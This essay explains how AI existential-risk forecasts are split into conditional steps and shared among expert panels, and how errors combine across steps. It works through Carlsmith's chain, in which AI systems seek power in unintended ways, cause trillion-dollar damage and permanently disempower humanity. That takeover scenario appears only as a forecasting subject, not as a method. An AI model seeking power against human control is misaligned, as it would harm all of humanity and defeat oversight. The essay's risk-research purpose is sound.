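# Giving each step of an AI risk forecast to a different group of experts

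## What does it mean to split an AI risk forecast among expert groups?

An AI risk forecast estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a specified harm by a given date. The harm may be as limited as a rise in computer crime or as extreme as human extinction. Some forecasters estimate the probability of the outcome directly. Others break the forecast into a chain of conditional questions, each of the form "given that A happens, how likely is B?", and multiply the probabilities together. Because these steps can require quite different knowledge, each could be given to the people who know most about it. For example, AI researchers could estimate how likely a capability is to arrive and economists how likely firms are to use it, though it is not obvious that splitting the forecast this way makes it more accurate.

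### A chain with six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a chain of claims that several groups of forecasters have since assessed for themselves. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, about the danger that people will build capable AI systems with faulty objectives, that the systems will seek power because power helps with almost any objective, and that humanity will permanently lose control of them. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true.

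| Step (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power over people would gain them. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
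| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent. The product is a lower bound because it leaves out power-seeking catastrophes that do not pass through all six steps, and he would have added a percentage point or two for those. When he used low-end and high-end values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations stood out to him.

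In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new numbers for the steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he described the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future as "double-digit". That estimate has no 2070 deadline and covers more than power-seeking, so it can't be compared directly with the estimates in the table.

### Why the numbers multiply

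The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the probability of A in which B happens as well: P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranged, this gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying the same move repeatedly gives the chain rule, which for Carlsmith's steps S1 to S6 reads:

P(S1 and S2 and … and S6) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × … × P(S6 | S1, …, S5)

The rule is exact even when the steps depend on one another, provided that whoever answers a step assumes all the earlier ones. Carlsmith's 65 per cent for the trillion-dollar failure in step 4 is high because the question assumes that people badly want these systems and that the dangerous ones look good enough to deploy. Without those assumptions, his own numbers imply only about 14 per cent, if such failures arise in no other way. A panel that shared all of Carlsmith's views about the world but ignored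 those assumptions could answer 14 instead of 65, which would lower the final figure from 5 per cent to about 1.

### Who knows what

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious choice for step 1. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe two research fields that study the progress of AI capabilities. Benchmarking builds tests to track what AI systems can do, and capability forecasting collects predictions about those capabilities. Karger and colleagues treat the economic consequences of capable AI as a separate question, studied in a large economics literature. This seems a good reason to divide the work.

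The remaining steps of Carlsmith's chain are harder to divide among experts. Economists seem suited to judge the incentives in step 2, but Carlsmith's main doubt was the technical possibility that firms might get most of their work done with collections of specialised systems that do not plan at all. Step 3 belongs to researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. But it also involves which systems will look attractive to deploy, and Carlsmith expected regulation, liability and public backlash to affect that. For step 4, security specialists know how systems fail under attack, but Carlsmith's reasoning depended partly on whether governments and firms would respond to earlier, smaller failures, and on his pessimism about international coordination. Political scientists could reasonably claim that part and most of step 5. Step 6 is largely a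 question about what makes the future valuable, which is closer to moral philosophy than to forecasting.

Generalist forecasters might claim to be the right experts for any of the six steps, arguing that they have a sense of how often dramatic predictions come true. Carlsmith himself wrote that his scenario seemed to him a very specific way for things to go, and that visions of the future of this type generally turn out wrong.

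The steps of a forecast do not match the divisions between professions, so a panel may need outside knowledge even for its own step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought a meaningful estimate needs people who understand both the domain of the harm and the development of AI, and that such people are rare. Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect knowledge of AI to spread, which would ease the problem.

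### Ways to arrange the panels

A panel is a group of people whose forecasts on a question are combined into one, for instance by taking the median. The simplest arrangement is a direct estimate, in which people give the probability of the final outcome, often called "p(doom)", without splitting the forecast into steps. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, as Axios reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

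Researchers can assign the steps of a chain to experts in three main ways. In a single-panel design, one panel answers every step. Carlsmith's original estimate is the limiting case, a panel of one. In a matched-panel design, each step goes to a different panel, chosen for its knowledge of that step. In a crossed design, several panels each answer every step, so that researchers can compare the answers and swap one panel's answer for another's.

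Crossed designs have a fairly long history in this field. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts to assume that machine intelligence of roughly human level exists, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years. The two groups they classed as theoretical gave medians of 60 and 90 per cent, and the two technical groups gave 50 and 55. The choice of panel for that step could therefore change the product of a chain by a factor of 1.8. Karger and colleagues put the same questions to economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public.

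A crossed design is the most useful of the three for research because it contains the other two. If five panels each answer all six steps, researchers can take each step's answer from any panel and build 5⁶ = 15,625 different chains, including five single-panel chains and whichever matched chain seems most sensible. However, specialists who must answer six questions have less time for the one they know, so a matched chain assembled afterwards may understate what they could do with a single step and a month to think about it.

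Who sits on a panel is a separate choice. A panel can include subject experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the topic, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Karger and colleagues note that the term "superforecaster" comes from early research on geopolitical forecasting. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought superforecasters might partly substitute for scarce specialists, but had doubts about using them for highly technical steps, such as estimating how far a given AI capability helps an attacker through one stage of a cyberattack.

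Panels also differ in how their members exchange views. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to help experts give more weight to an argument than to the seniority of the person who made it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review that found 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024, in areas from health care to manufacturing.

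In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views design a joint study to find out what would change their minds. They do not need to end up agreeing. They look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's forecast of the final outcome. If two people agree on Carlsmith's first four steps but differ by a factor of ten on the fifth, the crux probably concerns how a failure that causes a trillion dollars of damage might turn into a permanent loss of control.

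### Two expectations

Carlsmith's own report illustrates the case for matching each step to experts on it. He concentrated on steps 2 to 5. For step 1 he relied on his colleagues' investigations and on expert opinion, and he said he had not thought very much about step 6. Any single panel will similarly know less about some steps than others. The chain rule multiplies the steps' probabilities, so a poorly informed answer affects the result as much as a careful one, and halving any step halves the result. Replacing the weakest answers with those of people who have spent years on the question should help.

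One reason for doubt is that separate panels may still make the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If one panel forecasts the first ability, another forecasts the second, and both expect too much of the next generation of models, both forecasts will be too high. The chain rule does not prevent such correlated errors, because it accounts for dependence between events, not between forecasters' mistakes. Recruitment can also produce correlated errors. Carlsmith observed that he and the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. The same could easily be true of a panel of alignment researchers and a panel of AI policy specialists, however different their training.

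The other doubt is about framing mismatch, where the event one panel forecasts differs from the event the next panel assumes. Carlsmith conceded that his steps were too imprecise for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about a step may be interpreting it differently. He added that a single person can at least keep to one interpretation throughout. A matched-panel design gives up that advantage. Machine-learning researchers might rate step 1 as very likely while picturing a competent office assistant that makes plans, and political scientists might then answer step 5 while picturing a master strategist. Multiplying their answers would not give the probability of any one scenario. More exact definitions would help, although Carlsmith warned that overly precise ones can artificially narrow the set of scenarios.

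Both expectations are reasonable, and both can be true. Specialists may be better at forecasting their own step, but the mismatches may cancel out that advantage.

### Steps and people are separate questions

If a matched-panel chain gives 2 per cent and a survey of direct estimates gives 10, the lower number may result from splitting the forecast into steps rather than from using specialists. Carlsmith listed several ways in which answering step by step can lead people to underestimate the total. They may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. They may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so that each additional step lowers the total. The outcome may also come about by a route that the chain omits. Critics call the resulting underestimate the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith replied that direct estimates have the opposite weakness, because people may overlook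 how many things have to happen. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent, but he considered this a weak test because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

The wording of the steps can matter as much as their number. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the chain of steps in Carlsmith's report for treating the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when one could equally ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. Eli suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers everyone's estimates. If so, any panel's estimates for these steps would be too low, and choosing different experts would not correct them.

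Researchers can separate the effect of using steps from the effect of choosing who answers by changing one thing at a time. To measure the effect of using steps, they can compare a panel's direct estimate with the estimate the same panel produces by answering every step. They can then compare that step-by-step estimate with one in which each step, worded identically, goes to a panel with the relevant expertise, which measures the effect of choosing who answers.

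### What can count as evidence

Even a clean comparison would only show that two methods give different numbers. Finding out which is more accurate requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, normally many of them. For example, about one in 20 of the events to which a forecaster gives 5 per cent should happen. A forecast of existential catastrophe by 2070 can be checked against one outcome at most. If 2070 passes safely, that will favour a forecaster who said 1 per cent over one who said 5 per cent by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.95. The later steps may never have outcomes, because if nobody can build the systems in step 1, nobody will find out whether the other five answers were right. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since the models exist to help people avoid the events that would validate them.

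Some steps are easier to check than the whole forecast. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing parts of a risk model with controlled trials, such as trials of how much unrestricted access to an AI system helps novice hackers. Such a trial can show that a panel was wrong about one stage of an attack, but it provides little evidence about whether humanity would recover from a failure on the scale of step 4.

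Track records on shorter-term questions are another source of evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says one aim was to see whether short-run accuracy goes together with particular views about the long run. The institute has since scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. How much this result bears on 2070 depends on whether skill at forecasting three years ahead carries over to fifty, which nobody has been able to test.

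The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned groups of experts to the steps of shorter chains, with deadlines a year or two away, and scored the probabilities obtained by multiplying their estimates. Nobody appears to have run one. Fields such as nuclear safety have long built such chains, and some have given different parts to different specialists, so forecasters can at least learn from their experience where problems tend to arise when one panel hands over to the next.

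## Does breaking a forecast into steps make it more accurate?

Researchers call breaking a question into parts "decomposition", and they have compared it with direct estimation since the 1970s. They usually asked people to estimate quantities listed in an almanac, such as a year's wheat harvest, and rarely asked for the probability of a future event. Decomposition made some of those estimates much more accurate and others clearly less accurate.

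### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 business students. About half of each class, chosen at random, answered direct questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The others estimated several parts that together gave a total, including the country's population, the percentage of people who smoked or chewed tobacco, and how much each of them used in a day. To measure error, the researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so if the true value was 10, answers of 2 and 50 were both wrong by a factor of 5.

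For tobacco, the median error in the first set of classes was a factor of 103 for direct answers and 2.1 for answers in steps. In two other sets, the median error fell from 18 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Answers in steps were less accurate than direct answers in only one of 13 comparisons, and accuracy improved most on the problems students knew least about. Steps made almost no difference to estimates of the number of families in the country, which students could judge fairly well without them.

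The researchers had written the steps themselves, choosing parts that people had good general information about. In a small follow-up, 11 students who had to write their own steps did worse on both questions than 11 who were given steps, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994) suspected that breaking an estimate into steps helps mainly with numbers so large that people have no feel for them. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to answer directly or in steps. The table gives the average error factor (a geometric mean) for each of the ten quantities.

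| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Direct | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents to date | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
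| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |

Breaking the estimate into steps made it more accurate for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but less accurate for three of the four smaller ones. The worst result was for Argentine immigration, where the true figure was 2,800. The steps included the population of the United States, so people had to get from hundreds of millions down to a few thousand. They also disagreed about each step as widely as about the total, which suggests that the steps were no easier to estimate than the total.

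MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions for breaking an estimate into parts successfully. The total should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not strongly tend in the same direction. If two factors are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high, and six such factors would roughly triple the result.

Breaking problems into steps did little to improve people's calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right. Those who answered directly expected 38.9 per cent of their answers to be within a tenth of the true value, but only 10.9 per cent were. Those who used steps expected 32.6 per cent and achieved 9.0 per cent. They also rated their knowledge lower than the direct group did, perhaps because the extra work made the problems feel harder. MacGregor and Armstrong later thought they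 should have asked how difficult each part was. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) had asked this in *Divide and Conquer?*, and their participants found the parts easier than the whole.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to AI risk. Accuracy improved most for numbers that people cannot picture. People can picture a probability of 5 or 10 per cent, but perhaps not one in ten million. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to confuse people as very large ones do, but they tested only large ones. Breaking a forecast into steps may therefore be more useful to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely than to someone who thinks it is merely unlikely.

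### Experiments with probabilities

One way to decompose a probability is to consider a related event. To estimate the chance of A, a forecaster estimates the chance of B, the chance of A if B happens, and the chance of A if B does not, then combines them:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Estimates calculated from conditional probabilities were more accurate than direct estimates, and they changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. The paper attributes these gains to the arithmetic, which reduces random errors and makes overly extreme answers less common.

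Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, had earlier modelled how random error in the parts carries over into the combined estimate. A simple case shows when that error shrinks. Suppose that every answer a person gives, direct or partial, contains an independent random error of the same typical size. Write q for P(B), a for P(A | B) and b for P(A | not B). For small errors, the variance of the combined estimate, relative to that of a direct one, is approximately:

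q² + (1 − q)² + (a − b)²

Decomposition gives a more reliable estimate when this is below 1, which happens when (a − b)² is less than 2q(1 − q). If B has a 50 per cent chance and raises the chance of A from 40 to 60 per cent, the variance falls by almost half. If B has a 5 per cent chance and raises the chance of A from 10 to 90 per cent, the variance rises by more than half, because a small error in the chance of B now changes the estimate for A much more.

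A chain like Carlsmith's leaves less room for error, because it multiplies the answers without averaging them. When the errors are small and independent, the squares of the steps' relative errors add up to roughly the square of the final estimate's relative error. Six equally uncertain steps will therefore be more reliable than a direct estimate only if the relative error on each is below 1/√6, or about 41 per cent, of the direct estimate's. A forecaster whose direct estimates are typically off by 30 per cent of their value would need to be within about 12 per cent on every step. Meeting this condition would not guarantee greater accuracy, because someone who makes the same mistake every time is perfectly reliable.

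The 1996 experiments therefore give only weak support to multiplying a chain of steps. Controlled tests of that method are scarce. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post on a forecasting forum, quotes a 2006 review that found few comparisons with a control group. Several of those were about extending a series of past figures, for instance by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. The post suggests a small experiment on probability forecasts. Four forecasters, randomly assigned to use steps or not, would spend 20 minutes on each question and could together make 70 forecasts in under six hours. Fixing the time matters because, as one reader replied, asking for steps makes people think more, and the extra effort alone could improve their forecasts.

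### The multiple-stage fallacy

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes largely the same weaknesses of chains that Carlsmith listed. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, used an example from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave each a 50 per cent chance. Multiplied together, these give just under 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two was 25 per cent by Silver's numbers, but 74 per cent on prediction markets.

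Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably not fully conditioned each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster had thought, and so more likely to survive the fifth. Forecasters may know this and still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one happen.

Avoiding high probabilities greatly lowers a forecast made of six steps. Someone who believes an outcome is 80 per cent likely must give the steps an average of over 96 per cent each for their product to be 80 per cent. If they cautiously give each step 90 per cent, the product is 53 per cent. A sceptic who wants a low number can get one by adding more steps.

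Yudkowsky did not think that omitted routes had played a critical part in Silver's error, but he had often seen the problem elsewhere.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the criticism to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Soares argued that if people choose middling probabilities for every step, the result will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, or about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between the two. Soares's own estimates came to 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with six, even though he was watching for the effect.

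Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the skill was in choosing steps that capture how many independent uncertainties a claim contains. If one hidden factor would make several steps more likely, it should be its own step. In Silver's case, that step might have been whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, with some probability left for his winning even if he was not. Carlsmith did partly concede the point about conditioning, saying he had been thinking about revising his fifth step because worlds in which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage may overlap more with worlds in which humanity loses control than he had assumed.

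I would separate the mistakes Yudkowsky describes from how often people make them.

Yudkowsky's logic is sound, but his evidence is a handful of examples, and Silver's forecast became famous because it failed. Even when a forecaster is well calibrated, one in 50 of the events they give a 2 per cent chance will happen. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw no particular evidence that the problem was common. Another, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembered the top forecasters multiplying the probabilities of stages all the time.

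### Routes that a chain leaves out

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a large city within five years. They give criminals a 50 per cent chance of obtaining a good enough AI system, a 20 per cent chance of then using it to get into the grid's controls, and a 50 per cent chance of then causing the blackout. The product is 5 per cent. But government hackers might also cause a blackout using their own AI systems, with a probability of, say, 4 per cent. If the two routes are independent, the probability of a blackout by at least one of them is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8 per cent. The original chain left out over 40 per cent of the risk even though every number in it may have been right, so assigning better experts to its three steps would not have fixed the error.

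People are bad at noticing when a list of possible causes is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 per cent of failures to that branch. Others saw a version without three of the main branches, so their figure for "other" should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

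Listing more routes to an outcome can also make it seem more likely than it is. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description seems more likely because it brings more possibilities to mind. Students in one of their studies put the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes at 58 per cent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 per cent. The true figure was 92 per cent, so the detail made the estimate more accurate. But listing unnatural causes separately raised the estimate for those from 32 to 53 per cent, when the true figure was 8 per cent.

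Splitting an outcome into successive steps therefore tends to lower its estimated probability, while splitting it into alternative routes tends to raise it. If a direct estimate differs from a decomposed one, the difference does not show which is more accurate.

### How a chain can overstate risk

A chain of steps lowers the probability of the outcome it describes, whether that is catastrophe or survival. Soares illustrated this with a chain in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent and safety-conscious. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival and a 77.5 per cent chance of disaster. Soares did not endorse those numbers. Carlsmith objected that humanity might well survive without all three conditions, so this chain omits routes to safety, just as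 a chain for catastrophe can omit routes to harm.

Forecasters' reluctance to give extreme answers can also make a multi-step estimate of the risk of catastrophe too high, if some of the steps are very unlikely. If three steps each have a true probability of 1 per cent, the outcome has a one-in-a-million chance. A forecaster who thinks 1 per cent is overconfident and answers 5 per cent for each step will get 125 in a million.

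Carlsmith also doubted that most of the risk came from scenarios his chain left out. He thought almost any AI catastrophe would involve the later steps, such as enormous damage and a loss of human control. The omitted scenarios he found most plausible were catastrophes that happen without strong incentives to build the systems, and ones where alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway.

### Tests with language models

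Language models can answer hundreds of questions in both forms, which makes large experiments much cheaper. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 100 questions about events in December 2024. They compared 37 sets of instructions with a plain request for a probability. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

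Instructions to decompose the event made the score worse by 0.007, which could easily be chance. Instructions to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability on each piece of evidence, made it worse by 0.030, well beyond chance. Decomposition also moved forecasts further from 50 per cent without making them more accurate. The average forecast was 46.0 per cent with decomposition and 45.3 per cent with the plain request, so decomposition did not lower forecasts overall, whereas a strong multiple-stage effect might have lowered them.

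*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with newer models. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then used this material to make the final forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4 per cent of random resamplings of the data. The improvement came from calibration, while the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

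However, Gemini 3 Pro did not have to multiply probabilities. It could leave out a sub-question or consider a route that none of them covered. It also had more research to draw on, some of it two days newer. The experiment supports using sub-questions to gather evidence, but it doesn't show that multiplying step probabilities is more accurate than forecasting directly.

Choosing useful sub-questions in advance is also difficult. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models which factual questions their forecasts would depend on, then compared the answers with the points on which repeated forecasts disagreed. They used 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The two lists overlapped less than they would have under random relabelling. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, for example, a model named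 the airline's cash reserves in advance, but forecasts can differ over how much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy. The study did not measure accuracy, but steps written before anyone has thought through the forecast may divide the question poorly.

### When steps help

The case for breaking a forecast into steps is strongest when people find the parts easier to estimate than the whole. To check this, MacGregor and Armstrong proposed first testing the question on about 20 people and comparing how much their answers vary. If the answers vary less for the total than for the parts or the recombined result, a direct estimate is the better choice.

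When estimating each step in a chain of probabilities, the forecaster also has to assume that the earlier steps have come true, and be willing to say 97 per cent if that is what follows. The chain needs to cover the other main routes to the outcome; otherwise its product is only a lower bound. Soares suggests writing a second chain for the opposite outcome, which is a useful test because the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. If they do not, at least one chain has left something out or contains a wrong number.

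MacGregor and Armstrong also mentioned that a forecaster could send different parts to different experts, but everyone in their experiment came from the same pool of volunteers. Specialists might find the parts easier than those volunteers did. But they would also have to assume that events outside their own field had happened, which makes it harder to imagine what else would be true.

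## How do errors combine when different panels answer different steps?

Specialists may make smaller errors on the step they know best, but the accuracy of the final forecast depends on how the errors from all the steps combine. Errors partly cancel when one panel guesses too high and the next too low, but they multiply when every panel guesses too high. Matching panels to steps can also add error because the panels may frame the steps differently. Nobody has measured the sizes of these errors or the correlations between them for AI risk, so the worked examples use illustrative values.

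### The error of a product

Errors are easiest to describe as factors, as in the experiments with quantities. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the error in the logarithm of the product is the sum of the errors in the logarithms of the steps.

Suppose that the log errors average zero, that each has a standard deviation of s, and that the errors on any two steps have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. A chain of k steps has k variances of s² and k(k − 1)/2 pairs with a covariance of r s², which gives:

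variance of the log of the product = k s² + k(k − 1) r s² = k s² (1 + (k − 1) r)

This example has five steps with s = 0.5, so a panel is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.65 on each step. The table shows the resulting error in the product. "Typical" means one standard deviation, so if the log errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of forecasts will be at least this close.

| Correlation between steps (r) | Variance | Typical error of the product | Typical range of forecasts if the truth is 5% |
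|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | factor of 3.1 | 1.6% to 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | factor of 6.9 | 0.7% to 35% |
| 1 | 6.25 | factor of 12.2 | 0.4% to 61% |

The panels are equally good at their own steps in all three rows. Only the correlation differs, and it matters more in longer chains. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the variance of a five-step chain and triples that of a nine-step chain.

Errors on different steps can also be negatively correlated. Someone who overestimates how fast AI will improve may also overestimate how fast defences will improve, and the two mistakes partly cancel. A single panel could benefit from this cancellation, which a matched-panel design might lose.

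The formula is an approximation because probabilities cannot exceed 100 per cent. For example, a panel can't overestimate a step by a factor of 1.65 if the step's true probability is 95 per cent. The formula works best for steps with probabilities well below 100 per cent, which also lower the product most.

### Why a bigger panel may not help

Averaging many people's answers removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error they all share. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of sources with dependent errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be remarkably low.

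For J equally accurate experts, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two, the equivalent number of independent experts is:

J / (1 + (J − 1) ρ)

As a panel grows, the number of independent experts it is worth approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no panel is worth more than two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called it surprising that an additional correlated expert usually contributes so little.

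High correlations between experts seem to be common. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study they describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were that strongly correlated, the 13 would be worth 1.6 independent forecasters. The true number of independent forecasters could be higher, because the correlation between forecasts also includes agreement among good forecasters who are right.

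Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts' opinions correlate. In their model, experts see the same evidence, weigh it differently, and add some random error. Suppose two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.5, one expert gives the first piece twice the weight of the second, and another expert does the reverse. Without random error, their opinions still have a correlation of 0.93. Even if the evidence were uncorrelated, the correlation between their opinions would be 0.8. Panels from different professions may therefore share many errors if they all rely on the same benchmark results and company announcements.

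The same limit applies to a whole chain. Suppose each person's log error on each of five steps has a variance of 1. Of this, 0.25 comes from optimism about AI progress that the whole panel shares and that affects every step equally. The other 0.75 is personal and unrelated from step to step. The product of one person's five answers will typically be wrong by a factor of 24. Taking the geometric mean of 25 people's answers reduces this to 12.6, but adding more people cannot reduce it below 12.2 because the shared optimism remains. The large panel therefore ends up in the bottom row of the table.

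A more varied panel can help more than a larger one, even if the experts who add the variety are less accurate. Broomell and Budescu reproduce a formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth for the correlation between a group's average forecast and the truth. If five experts' forecasts each have a correlation of 0.50 with the truth and 0.8 with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.55 with the truth. If the forecasts instead have a correlation of 0.45 with the truth and 0.4 with one another, the average reaches 0.62. This supports mixing people within a panel as well as using different panels.

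### One panel or five

Matched panels could reduce both s, because specialists know their own step better, and r, because people from different fields may make different mistakes. Suppose that a single panel answering all five steps has s = 0.6 and r = 0.4, while five matched panels have s = 0.5 and r = 0.1:

- **Single panel:** 5 × 0.36 × (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 4.68, a typical error of a factor of 8.7.
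- **Matched panels:** 5 × 0.25 × (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 1.75, a typical error of a factor of 3.8.

With these numbers, most of the advantage comes from the panels making different mistakes. Reducing s alone would lower the variance from 4.68 to 3.25, while reducing r alone would lower it to 2.52. A matched-panel design that recruits excellent specialists from one social circle could miss the larger benefit of a lower r.

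However, a five-step chain has four handovers between panels, and framing mismatch can occur at each one. If each mismatch adds a log error with standard deviation t, independent of the other errors, the variance for matched panels becomes 1.75 + 4t².

| Typical mismatch per handover | Typical error with matched panels |
|---|---|
| None | factor of 3.8 |
| Factor of 1.5 | factor of 4.7 |
| Factor of 2 | factor of 6.8 |
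| Factor of 2.35 | factor of 8.7, the same as the single panel |
| Factor of 3 | factor of 13 |

Matched panels do better until t reaches about 0.86, a factor of 2.35 per handover. This break-even point assumes that the mismatches are independent. Each panel might instead imagine a slightly more dangerous system than the previous panel did. If four mismatches of a factor of 1.5 all go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, even if every panel answers its own version of the question perfectly. When mismatches always share a direction, the break-even point falls to a factor of 1.53 per handover.

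The advantage also shrinks if the specialists share more errors than expected. If the matched panels have the same correlation between steps as the single panel, 0.4, they break even at a factor of 1.8 per handover, again assuming independent mismatches. However, the comparison favors the single panel by assuming that it has no framing mismatch. Carlsmith pointed out that a single person can keep to one interpretation, but the 20 members of a panel may each have a different one.

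### What separate panels discard

When the same people answer every step, researchers can see how answers to different steps are correlated. They lose this information when they replace each panel's answers with a single number.

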